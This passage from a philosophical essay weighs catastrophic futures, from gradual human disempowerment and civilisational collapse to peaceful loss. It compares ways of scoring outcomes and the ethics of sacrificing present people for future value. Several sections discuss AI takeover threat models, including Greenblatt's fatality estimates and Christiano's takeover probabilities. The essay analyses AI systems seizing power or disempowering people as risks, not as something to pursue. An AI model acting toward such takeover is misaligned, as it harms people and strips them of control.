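Peaceful loss was an invented case, but several paths that people take seriously resemble it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Firms need workers, who have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do all this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep relying on people fall behind. People gradually lose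 their wages and their power to strike or rebel, without any AI system seizing control. Obvious remedies can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and hands out the money, its citizens rely on it for their income but it no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of gradual disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but their share of the economy and influence over it shrink towards nothing. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce and share more art than ever but have little say in the states around them. They regard this as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life gets worse, so it comes close to peaceful loss. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.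 This could end in extinction, and presumably in a great many early deaths, so a gradual path is not always one on which few people die. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or an uprising partway through could turn the gradual path into a collapse.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more comfortable version. Superintelligent AI systems take nearly all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, but they care slightly about people and keep them alive and well, since this takes only a tiny share of the resources. Most of us would probably protect an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were easy and safe. Commenters doubt that slight concern would be enough. One points out that billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars, even though they would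 hardly miss the money. The author concedes that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then still have a future of sorts, but 8 billion people would have died in the transition and nearly all the galaxies would be lost.

Humanity could also shrink through low birth rates. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories whose populations had peaked by 2026 because of falling birth rates rather than war or famine. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a new estimate that the world's population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations expects. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, calculate that if fertility everywhere settled at the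 American rate of 1.66, births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. If people lived 80 years, 20 million births a year would sustain a population of 1.6 billion. Three centuries of low fertility could bring the population most of the way down to the billion survivors of the collapse, without early deaths. Geruso and Spears worry that so few people might be unable to sustain a complex economy, or to survive a disaster that a larger population could withstand.

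Finally, successors such as genetically enhanced descendants or conscious machines might replace people. Greaves does not count this as a loss in itself. If the last human generation has no children but happy machines take over, F could be 100. If the machines feel nothing and never create anyone who does, F is 0 and the path is a childless extinction, though the two outcomes could look identical from outside. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a stricter test, under which alien AI systems belong to the future of humanity only if its members would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it. Galaxies full of happy machines could fail that test, but someone who holds the total view has no reason to apply it.

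### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill separates two ways to improve the future. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, and *flourishing* is how good the future will be, on average, if we do avoid one. In his example, which is close to his own view, we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is then 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is therefore 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. He doesn't conclude that flourishing deserves priority, because it may be much harder to influence.

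Neither surviving nor flourishing is defined by how many people die. A collapse with certain recovery counts as surviving, although it kills seven people in eight. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines "not-Surviving" as anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value. If AI systems with worthless aims took over permanently and kept everyone comfortable on a small share of the resources, humanity would not have survived in this sense, even if nobody died. Peaceful loss, with F = 10, is a failure to flourish.

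### How likely must recovery be?

With a probability p of full recovery, the collapse is worth 100p − D, so it has a higher expected value than peaceful loss when

p > (10 + D)/100

On the total view, D depends on how many lives F = 100 stands for.

| Lives in the best future | Cost of 7 billion deaths, in points | Chance of recovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.00007 | Just over 10% |
| 10¹² | 0.7 | 10.7% |
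| 80 billion | 8.75 | 18.75% |
| 20 billion | 35 | 45% |
| 7.8 billion | 90 | About 100% |

*Anyone who also counts the suffering on the way adds S to D.*

Most published estimates of the chance of recovery are well above 18.75%, though they mainly concern regaining industry or population, not everything in F. If those estimates are roughly right, a total utilitarian who expects a large future should consider the collapse better than peaceful loss.

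The conclusion is harder to accept when the gentle path leaves less than 10 points. If fertility stays at 1.66 until humanity dies out, 30 billion more people will live instead of 10¹⁶, and the collapse is better as long as the chance of recovery exceeds about four in a million. If AI systems leave people one galaxy out of 4 billion, and nothing of value happens in the others, a chance of recovery of about one in 4 billion is enough, provided the best future would contain about 10²⁴ lives. People who distrust expected value when probabilities are tiny have good reason to distrust it here.

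The 10% threshold also depends on a rebuilt civilisation realising everything the future could offer, which MacAskill's view of flourishing gives reason to doubt. He expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one, so a peaceful loss with F = 10 is no worse than what he expects on average. If a rebuilt civilisation were also worth only 10 in expectation, the collapse would be worth 10p − D, which is below 10 however likely recovery is. If it were worth 20, recovery would have to be more than 50% likely, even ignoring the deaths. The collapse is better only if the people who rebuild have distinctly better prospects than people after the peaceful loss. Forethought suggests a reason for pessimism: a world in need of saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, and so to have a worse future if it survives. A world that failed to prevent a collapse presumably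 had the same problem, though its survivors might build better institutions.

### The five cases on four views

The next table ranks the original cases from best (1) to worst (5). It assumes that recovery is certain but takes centuries, that 10¹⁶ people could live in the best future, that most people alive today survive to enjoy the results of the smooth transition, and that the last generation in the childless case is content.

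| Case | Total view | Person-affecting view | Equivalence view | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Collapse with recovery | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Peaceful loss | 3 | 2 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Childless extinction | 4 | 2 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Violent extinction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

On the total view, the outcomes rank in order of F. Deaths affect the ranking only when two outcomes have the same F, so the smooth transition ranks above the collapse with recovery, and childless extinction ranks above violent extinction.

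On a person-affecting view, the smooth transition ranks first because it benefits nearly everyone now alive. If each of its million victims loses 40 years, the total loss is 40 million years, or less than two days for each of the 8 billion people alive. The survivors need to gain only slightly more than that each to make up for the loss. Peaceful loss and childless extinction tie for second because everyone lives out a normal life in both. The collapse ranks next, and violent extinction ranks last because it kills the most people. If the good future arrived only after everyone now alive had died, the smooth transition would fall to third place.

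An equivalence view is strictly a view about extinction, so the table extends it by counting only suffering and early deaths on every path. Peaceful loss and childless extinction tie for first because they have no early deaths, and the smooth transition comes third because of its million deaths. The collapse ranks above violent extinction unless the survivors' hardships are worse than another billion deaths. But someone who holds an equivalence view of extinction can still care how well any later people live, and might well rank the smooth transition above peaceful loss.

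The last column counts only suffering, using the invented amounts from the earlier comparison: 2 units in the peaceful loss, 30 in the magnificent future and 20 more on the way through a collapse. If violent extinction involves 10, the smooth transition ranks below it, because even a wonderful civilisation contains some suffering if it is large enough. MacAskill tentatively weights suffering four to ten times as heavily as happiness. At four times, the smooth transition scores 10, peaceful loss 4, childless extinction 0, violent extinction −40 and the collapse −70. At ten times, the order is the same as if only suffering counted. MacAskill would probably dispute the amounts, since he expects people to create suffering less often than they miss chances to create something good.

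The total view ranks the collapse above peaceful loss. Other views could do so only if they put enormous weight on the number or quality of later lives. Frick's reasons for keeping humanity going, for example, do not obviously favour the collapse, because humanity survives in a peaceful loss too.

### Would a gentle loss be permanent?

The break-even formula already allows for the deaths being certain and the recovery only possible, since it multiplies the 100 points by p but subtracts D in full. A score of 10 means that the contented world is worth no more than a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Anyone who would not give up a secure and contented world for a 12% chance on those terms should therefore give it a higher score. If they would want a 60% chance, its F is 60, and the collapse needs a chance of recovery above 60% even before they count the deaths.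 Such a person doubts that a contented world could be worth as little as 10. MacAskill thinks it could, because what most people picture as utopia may be much closer in value to the present world than to the best feasible future.

A bigger problem for the collapse is that people on a gentle path are still alive and may be able to change course. If there is a chance c that they do so early on and reach the best future, the gentle path is worth 10 + 90c. With c at 20%, it is worth 28 points, so the collapse is better only if the chance of recovery is above 28%. If correction is as likely as recovery, the gentle path is always better, because both paths are worth 100 if things go well, the gentle path is still worth 10 if they go badly, and nobody on it dies early in either case.

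The chance of correction depends on what has gone wrong. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300. They add that no population with low fertility has ever returned to replacement and stayed there. *How do longtermists respond to with a whimper depopulation* calls such long projections unconvincing, because low fertility is very recent and a shrinking population would make housing cheaper. Neither side has much evidence about the next three centuries, but nothing would prevent people from having more children if they wanted to.

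Disempowerment would be harder to reverse. According to Kulveit and colleagues, societies that neglected basic human needs have eventually collapsed because they depended on the people they neglected. A state whose workers and police were AI systems would not face that limit. Correction might be quite likely early on and nearly impossible later. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents roughly the same view, that what remains possible depends on the period before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage.

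A world's current quality is a poor guide to whether it can still change. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can thrive, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. At first, such a world might be no better than one that had peacefully lost this ability.

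People making a real choice would not know which of the two histories they were in. Greaves notes that someone judging a takeover shortly afterwards could not be certain it was permanent, even if it seemed so. People can also mistake a permanent loss for a temporary one, like the hopeful subjects of her secretly permanent dictatorship. Suppose planners believe that a gentle loss is irreversible, when it actually has a 50% chance of correction, and that a collapse has a 40% chance of recovery. They will value the gentle path at 10 when it is worth 55, and so wrongly prefer the collapse, which is worth 40 at most. The total view still ranks a history that recovered against one that stayed stuck in the same way, but that ranking is a poor guide for people who must act before they know the outcome.

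### Does the order of good and bad periods matter?

So far, a year of misery has counted the same whether it comes before or after a golden age. But people often care about the order of events when they judge individual lives. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. Even if every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, he expects most people to think the improving life is better. If they are right, the value of a life is not just the sum of how good its moments are.

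Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not that later years simply count for more. If ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, they may be wasted even if a happy second marriage follows. If the same couple work through their troubles, those years become the foundation of their happiness. Similarly, learning from a misfortune can redeem it, whereas learning just as much from an encyclopaedia would only offset it.

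Masny argues in *The Shape of History* that benefits to some people do not redeem the suffering of others. Later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but that does not cancel what the victims suffered. On this view, a wise civilisation could not redeem the nuclear war its founders survived. A survivor who helps to rebuild might find that her own hardships had been worthwhile, but the 7 billion people who died would have no such compensation.

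Masny also denies that improvement is good in itself. He borrows from Frick an imaginary world of mayfly-like people, where each generation dies before the next one hatches. In one history of this world, storms and earthquakes become rarer and each generation fares better than the last, while in another the reverse happens. No generation affects any other, and Masny thinks the two histories are equally good. He adds that if an upward trend had value in itself, we could make history better in one respect just by making earlier people's lives worse. This is a convincing reason not to judge a collapse less bad because a long period of improvement follows it.

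Masny still thinks decline is usually worse than improvement, because it usually involves failing to conserve things worth keeping, such as languages, traditions, works of art and relations of equality. He regards such failures as bad in themselves if somebody's actions or neglect are to blame, but he doesn't regard successful conservation as good in itself. On this view, a nuclear war that destroyed these things would count against a history even if survivors later created others just as good, but an asteroid that did the same damage would not.

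This criticism also applies to peaceful loss. Masny thinks that when human life fails to improve over many generations, people have probably neglected practices such as art and the fight against disease, which tend to bring improvements when sustained. Even a smooth transition may end valuable ways of life, as the Industrial Revolution did, though he thinks the reduction in poverty outweighed that loss. He suggests that the badness of losing something is proportional to its value, but he has no general method for weighing a lost language or tradition against well-being. His account therefore leaves open whether the collapse or the peaceful loss is worse overall.

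## Should an outcome score count the deaths on the way?

Someone who can't decide whether the collapse or the peaceful loss is worse may still have to grade both. People who forecast how advanced AI will turn out, or who set goals for it, often use an *outcome score*, a number or grade for how good a whole future is. They have to decide whether two futures that end up equally good should get the same score if 7 billion people die on the way to one of them.

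### An "okay" outcome, with one exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, set up a Manifold prediction market called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which people bet on why the arrival of human-level AI went well, supposing that it did. To count as okay, an outcome must achieve at least 20% of the value that was attainable if everything had gone right, meaning roughly that a superintelligence did what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Existing humans must also not "suffer death or any other awful fates".

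Most of the explanations listed in the market involve solving the technical problems or slowing AI down. In option L, present civilisation crashes before anyone builds powerful AI, and the next civilisation is wiser and better at running things. Yudkowsky adds that this outcome will count as okay even if many people now alive die, but he gives no reason for the exception on the market's page.

The exception waives only the condition about deaths, so the new civilisation must still achieve 20% of the attainable value. One trader thinks it never could, because too much of the universe would become unreachable while people rebuilt. Another replies that this depends on how well the new civilisation can use what the old one left behind. The second trader has the better argument, because even very slow rebuilding would take up little of a billion-year future, while a shortage of fuel and metals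 could eliminate nearly all of that future's value if it kept people on Earth permanently.

Early in 2026, traders gave option L a probability of about 2%. All the probabilities in the market are conditional on an okay outcome, so this was not a forecast that civilisation would crash.

The exception also depends on whether the crash comes before powerful AI. Suppose an AI system killed 7 billion people and the survivors then built a wise civilisation. The death toll and the eventual future could be the same as in option L, but the outcome would not be okay, because powerful AI came before the crash.

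The 20% requirement is severe. A civilisation that filled 4,000 of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies with happy people would have used a millionth of them. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, that future fails the requirement, just as extinction does. Some readers asked why 20% was acceptable and a tiny fraction was not. The reply was that the figure was arbitrary and personal, and was roughly the level worth trying for when the prospects look so bad.

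### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022, Nate Soares (Yudkowsky's co-author) and his colleague Rob Bensinger used a seven-grade scale that covers the part of the universe our descendants could reach.

| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans |
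| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

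The grades don't depend on how many people die along the way. The smooth transition and the collapse with certain recovery both count as strong utopias. Violent extinction and childless extinction both count as "unconscious meh", assuming that nothing conscious spreads through the universe in our place.

Peaceful loss loses 90% of the attainable value, so it cannot be a strong utopia. It could still be a weak one if a tenth of the best feasible future is at least as good as galaxies full of glorious human civilisations. MacAskill suspects that most people's idea of utopia falls far short of the best feasible future, which would make this quite possible. A world could therefore count as a utopia on this scale but not as okay in Yudkowsky's market.

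Soares graded several scenarios, including one in which a random alien species arrives tomorrow and takes over with the help of its own superintelligence. The grade for that scenario depends on what the aliens do with the galaxies, and hardly at all on what they do with 8 billion humans. This suits his question of how much value the universe could lose if humanity builds AI with the wrong goals, but it makes the grade a poor measure of how dangerous the aliens would be to people alive today.

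### Forecasting deaths and ruined futures separately

Paul Christiano helped invent training AI systems on human feedback, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In 2023 he tried to clear up confusion about his views by publishing several probabilities instead of one. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. He warned readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

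His figures imply at least a 26% chance that humanity ruins its future while most people live through those ten years. The chance is 26% if every future in which most people die is also a ruined one. It is higher if humanity recovers in some of those futures, and could in principle reach 46%. The two probabilities alone do not determine how often the two disasters happen together.

His recent warnings are more urgent and mostly concern takeover. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes him in September as expecting that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without more robust alignment. He was less definite about deaths, saying that "most people could die" if that happened. In lectures in Toronto in November, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one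 if development continued as fast as possible. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, and added that it would end human self-determination even if nobody died. On a podcast later that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%.

In the same lectures, however, Christiano gave a figure that combined different fates. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people could not go about life normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. A combined figure helps someone who wants to know whether to expect a normal life next year, but she cannot work out from it how likely she is to die. It would count a power cut lasting months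 the same as everyone's death, though these are very different outcomes.

Some of the difference disappears when other people repeat such numbers. The subheading of Wells's article is "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said". In the lecture passages Wells quotes, Christiano describes a takeover as roughly a coin flip on the fastest path and many deaths as reasonably likely if it happens, so many deaths from a takeover are less likely than not on that path. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. An AI accident could be the most likely cause of death without being probable, because it only has to be more likely than any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer.

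### How many would die in a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt separately estimated, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), how many people would die if AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He considers three ways people might die.

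The largest contribution comes from industrial growth. AI systems with no interest in people might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, killing everyone as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare people might be enough. The AI systems might care a little about people, or other beings that care, such as aliens, might reward them for sparing us. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have some such motive, and around a 15% chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people, after allowing for the possibility that the motive is stronger. Those figures give people about a 72% chance of surviving the growth. His final estimates are a 15% chance of extinction from this cause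 and about 30% of people dying on average.

AI systems might also actively want to kill people, for instance because of something odd they picked up in training. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, killing people might help AI systems gain or keep power. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, he expects that the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

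The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds up. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that all the causes together kill about 35% of people. The average share of people killed is then 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%. That total already includes the 25% for extinction, so adding the two headline figures would count those deaths twice.

Greenblatt uses "death" more broadly than usual. It includes altering people without their informed consent, either so drastically that they become someone else or in a way they would consider as bad as dying. It also includes copying someone's mind into a computer if they would object on reflection. He uses "extinction" more narrowly than usual, leaving out cases where people freely decide to die out, such as by all choosing not to have children, or to turn themselves into something else.

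A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes thinks there is at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AI systems would care about people even a little. The reader's main reason is that a lot of alignment work would have to succeed before an AI system cared about people in a way we would recognise, and if it had succeeded, there would probably have been no takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and keeping the rest of his reasoning, lowers the chance of surviving industrial growth from about 72% to 13%.

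Another critic expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people. This critic doubts that AI systems would kill billions and leave the rest alive, because people faced with boiling oceans would fight back, and the AI systems would then either lose or kill the rest. Similarly, few fatal air crashes kill about half of the passengers. Overall, the critic forecasts a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

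The 89% figure seems to depend on what counts as a takeover. It assumes that takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and that half of the people die on average in the middle group. But AI systems could also seize power without killing many people, as Greenblatt allows. If 20 of the critic's remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, the average would drop to 58%, not far from Greenblatt's own estimate. The two may therefore disagree more about how often a takeover would kill few people than about how deadly a violent one would be.

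Both agree that the answer should not change many decisions. Greenblatt says that for people with typical worldviews it probably matters little whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, because the survivors would still lose control of the future, which would probably be much worse. This is convincing for anyone who judges outcomes mainly by F, but much less so on a person-affecting view. In Bostrom's first timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, it is best to launch superintelligence once the expected share of people killed has fallen to 18.6%. That means launching when the chance of a takeover is 21% if a takeover kills 90% of people, or 74% if it kills only 25% and the survivors enjoy the same long lives as they would after a success. Survivors would probably fare much worse under an AI that had seized power, but the number of deaths clearly matters to the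 choice.

Whether a score counts deaths during the transition also affects the choice of precautions. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some measures could prevent those deaths without preventing an eventual takeover. Such measures would add almost nothing to a score based only on the long-term future.

### Four designs

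A score can leave deaths out, subtract them, use them to disqualify an outcome, or report them separately. The table applies each method to the five cases, assuming that recovery from the collapse is certain. The subtraction uses a future of 80 billion lives. To pass, an outcome needs an F of at least 20 and no more than 10 million transition deaths.

| Case | Future only | Future minus deaths | Pass mark with veto | Two numbers (F, deaths) |
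|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition | 100 | Just under 100 | Pass | 100, 1 million |
| Collapse with recovery | 100 | 91.25 | Fail | 100, 7 billion |
| Peaceful loss | 10 | 10 | Fail | 10, none |
| Childless extinction | 0 | 0 | Fail | 0, none |
| Violent extinction | 0 | −10 | Fail | 0, 8 billion |

### Leaving the deaths out

A score for the future alone leaves out deaths during the transition unless they change what happens later. If two futures both score 100, a reader can't tell from the scores that one of them began with the worst catastrophe in history. This kind of score does avoid counting the deaths twice, and an exact number needs no cut-offs, although grades do. On the scale used by Soares and Bensinger, a future drops from strong to weak utopia if it achieves 94.9% of its potential instead of 95%.

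The best argument for leaving deaths during the transition out of the score is that the score then has one clear use. Someone comparing ways to govern a settled civilisation long after the transition has no reason to count the deaths that came before. People who disagree about how bad death is can also agree on what the score measures. But calling a high score a "good outcome" or "utopia" is misleading, because those names suggest that most of us would live to see it. "Value after the transition" is a clearer name for what is being scored.

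### Subtracting them

Subtracting D from F counts the deaths, but their effect on the score can be too small to notice. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, the collapse scores 99.99993 and violent extinction scores −0.00008. Rounded to the nearest whole number, these are the same as the scores for the future alone. If the future could contain only 20 billion lives, the same collapse scores 65. The score therefore depends on the assumed number of future lives, which a reader cannot work out from the number alone, because 65 could also describe a mediocre future in which nobody died early.

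This design also makes double counting easy. Suppose a transition takes five years and people afterwards live for another 1,400. A woman who dies two years into the transition loses three years before it ends and 1,400 years after it. If F describes a world without her, it already leaves out those 1,400 years, so subtracting them in D counts them twice. To avoid this, D could include only the years lost before the transition ends, or F could leave out everyone alive today.

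Scores for whole histories have the same problem. MacAskill's scale and the area under Ord's curve both include the transition, so on the total view they already reflect the deaths. Subtracting D from them would make sense only if the deaths were bad in some further way, for example because dying early is unfair to the victims.

Still, this is the only one of the four designs that always gives a ranking and lets every death affect it. It has no cut-offs, because each additional death lowers the score slightly. It also works for gambles, since people can average the scores over the possible outcomes. Anyone who uses it has to choose a conversion rate between deaths and points. Planners who thought a collapse with certain recovery was only slightly worse than a smooth transition would have to say how many points they would subtract for 7 billion deaths, and others could then dispute that number.

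### Disqualifying outcomes with too many deaths

Yudkowsky's definition combines a pass mark with a veto, but he doesn't specify how many deaths trigger the veto. If one death is enough, the smooth transition fails because of its million deaths, as would almost any change on that scale. Yet the collapse with recovery could pass under option L, despite its 7 billion deaths, if it came before powerful AI. Few people designing a score would choose to fail the smooth transition and pass the collapse.

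The veto also needs a baseline. If the world safely delayed AI for thirty years, nearly 1.9 billion people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Including a long worldwide delay among the market's options makes little sense if those deaths disqualify it. The veto works better if it covers only deaths caused by the transition, measured against an agreed alternative.

A numerical limit on deaths would let the smooth transition pass, but the boundary would be arbitrary. If the limit is 10 million, the transition's million deaths do not trigger the veto. If the limit is one million, the transition passes, but one more death would make it fail. The veto would then allow a future with an F of 20 and a million deaths but reject one with an F of 100 and 1,000,001 deaths.

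This approach also ignores any deaths beyond the limit. With a limit of 10 million, an outcome with 11 million deaths counts as no better than one with 8 billion, since both fail. Suppose one plan offers a 50% chance of F = 100 with no early deaths, and otherwise kills everyone. A second plan offers a 49% chance of the same success, and otherwise leads to a contented world with F = 19 in which nobody dies early. Planners who want the highest chance of an okay outcome will choose the first plan. Under a rule meant to protect people, they accept 4 billion deaths in expectation to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. Expected F is also lower under the first plan, at 50 compared with nearly 59.

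Double counting does little harm in this design, because failing for two reasons counts the same as failing for one. But readers cannot see why an outcome failed. The three failures with a low F range from a contented world to the violent death of everybody on Earth.

A veto is better suited to setting goals than to comparing disasters. If a government or an AI company says it is aiming for a good future, people can reasonably want that goal to exclude futures in which billions of them die on the way. A veto does this without an estimate of how many people will ever live, which is a considerable advantage because serious estimates range from about 20 billion to 10²⁴. It can also cover fates other than death, such as lifelong servitude under an AI, which would not add to a death toll but would count as an awful fate in Manifold's market.

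### Reporting two numbers

Reporting F and the number of deaths side by side keeps both visible, and nobody has to choose a cut-off or a conversion rate. Double counting is unlikely as long as readers do not add the numbers together. The two numbers make it clear that the smooth transition is better than the collapse and that childless extinction differs from violent extinction. People with different moral views can use the same report. A total utilitarian will look mainly at F, and someone who holds a person-affecting view will look mainly at the number of deaths, although she will also want to know whether people now alive share in the good future.

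Reporting two numbers does not settle whether the collapse or the peaceful loss is worse. That is a real problem for a planner who must choose between them, but less of one for a forecaster, whose readers disagree about how to weigh deaths against long-term value. A single score would hide that disagreement by building in the forecaster's own weights.

A more serious weakness appears once the outcomes are uncertain. "Half of all people die on average" could mean certain death for half of humanity or an even chance of extinction, which are very different prospects on the total view. Greenblatt avoids some of this confusion by giving the chance of extinction as well as the average. Christiano's pair of estimates from 2023 has a different gap, because it does not show how much the two disasters overlap. A small table would fill it:

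| | Future not ruined | Future ruined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people die | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Most people live | 49% | 31% | 80% |
| Total | 54% | 46% | 100% |

*The totals follow Christiano's 2023 estimates. The division inside the table is invented.*

A collapse with recovery goes in the top left cell, and peaceful loss goes in the bottom right. A single probability of doom doesn't show either outcome separately. The table still leaves out suffering, so it doesn't distinguish a path on which survivors starve for centuries from one on which they recover quickly. A third figure for suffering would help, but few people would remember all three, and journalists would probably still put only one in the headline.

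## May deaths be caused or accepted for the sake of the future?

Even if a government knew F and the number of deaths for every available plan, it might still not know which plans it may carry out, because that depends partly on how the deaths would come about.

These four choices each result in about a million deaths on average. A ruler who has a million people shot *kills* them. A company that switches on a machine with a one in 8,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth *imposes a risk*. A rich government that builds bunkers for the survivors of some future catastrophe, using money that would have saved a million people from malaria, *fails to save* them. A regulator who holds back a cure for nearly everything that kills people *delays a benefit*, and a million people die in the six days before she approves it.

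A consequentialist compares these choices by their results, which so far are equal. Most other people think the ruler acts far worse than the government. They would want to know more about the company, such as whether the people at risk agreed to the risk and stand to gain from it. Delay is also hard to classify, because a regulator who stops a company from selling a cure is interfering with a rescue, which is arguably worse than not attempting one.

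### Sacrificing the living to a promised future

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen wrote *From the Other Shore* around the time he saw the revolutions of 1848 fail. A speaker in one of its dialogues asks whether living people are to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others can some day dance on the floor above. Herzen thought an infinitely distant goal was a trap rather than a goal, and that workers should at least get their wages or some pleasure from the work.

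Karl Popper made a similar case in his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*. He thought people who disagree about the ideal society cannot settle the matter by argument, so those determined to build one end up crushing their rivals. He wanted governments to work on concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead. He also rejected the excuse that one generation's misery is only a passing phase, because every generation passes and all have an equal right to consideration.

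Isaiah Berlin, who admired Herzen, returned to the theme in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). He said that anyone who truly believed in a final solution to humanity's problems would accept any sacrifice to achieve it. Adapting the proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, he said that people get into the habit of breaking eggs, but the omelette never appears. He also doubted that a perfect society was conceivable, since values such as liberty and equality conflict.

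Berlin anticipated the longtermist arithmetic in his remark about sacrifice. His doubt that perfection is possible does not refute it, because a longtermist needs only a very large number of good lives. Popper's advice counts heavily against starting a collapse to rescue humanity from a contented but mediocre future, but not against preventing a nuclear war or a plague, since these are concrete evils for people now alive.

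### Could longtermism excuse an atrocity?

Torres applied this kind of warning to longtermism in the 2021 Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will live in the far future by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected number of lives is the same, so Torres says they would have to toss a coin. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a breakdown of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", and concludes that longtermism contains all the ingredients for genocide in the name of future value.

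In *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2021) similarly warns that a focus on extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves our chances of spreading beyond Earth. He recalls that Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" justified exterminating or enslaving people (also in Common Dreams, 2021). He does not suggest that today's longtermists would countenance atrocities, but says Marx would not have either.

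Some people who care about the long term share this concern. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a forum post, accepts that the usual argument, at its extreme, could justify almost any atrocity for a tiny reduction in risk. It proposes giving the long-term future roughly the same total value as the short term, though it admits that this is hard to defend philosophically. If the whole future counts for as much as the 8 billion people now alive, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 80 future lives, rather than the 100 million that Bostrom calculated.

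Torres's buttons are a choice about whom to save, and someone can be indifferent between two rescues without thinking that killing is permissible. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients may toss a coin, but she may not kill one patient to get an organ for the other. Indifference between the buttons leads to permitting genocide only if we add the premise that people may do whatever has the best results. Consequentialists accept that premise, so the charge is much more serious for them.

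Singer is a utilitarian, so his objection is better understood as a worry about misuse. People in power may use an idea to excuse killing even if the people who proposed it ruled killing out. His examples show that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Environmentalists also ask for sacrifices for future generations, and their movement has no comparable record of mass killing.

### Killing everyone and starting again

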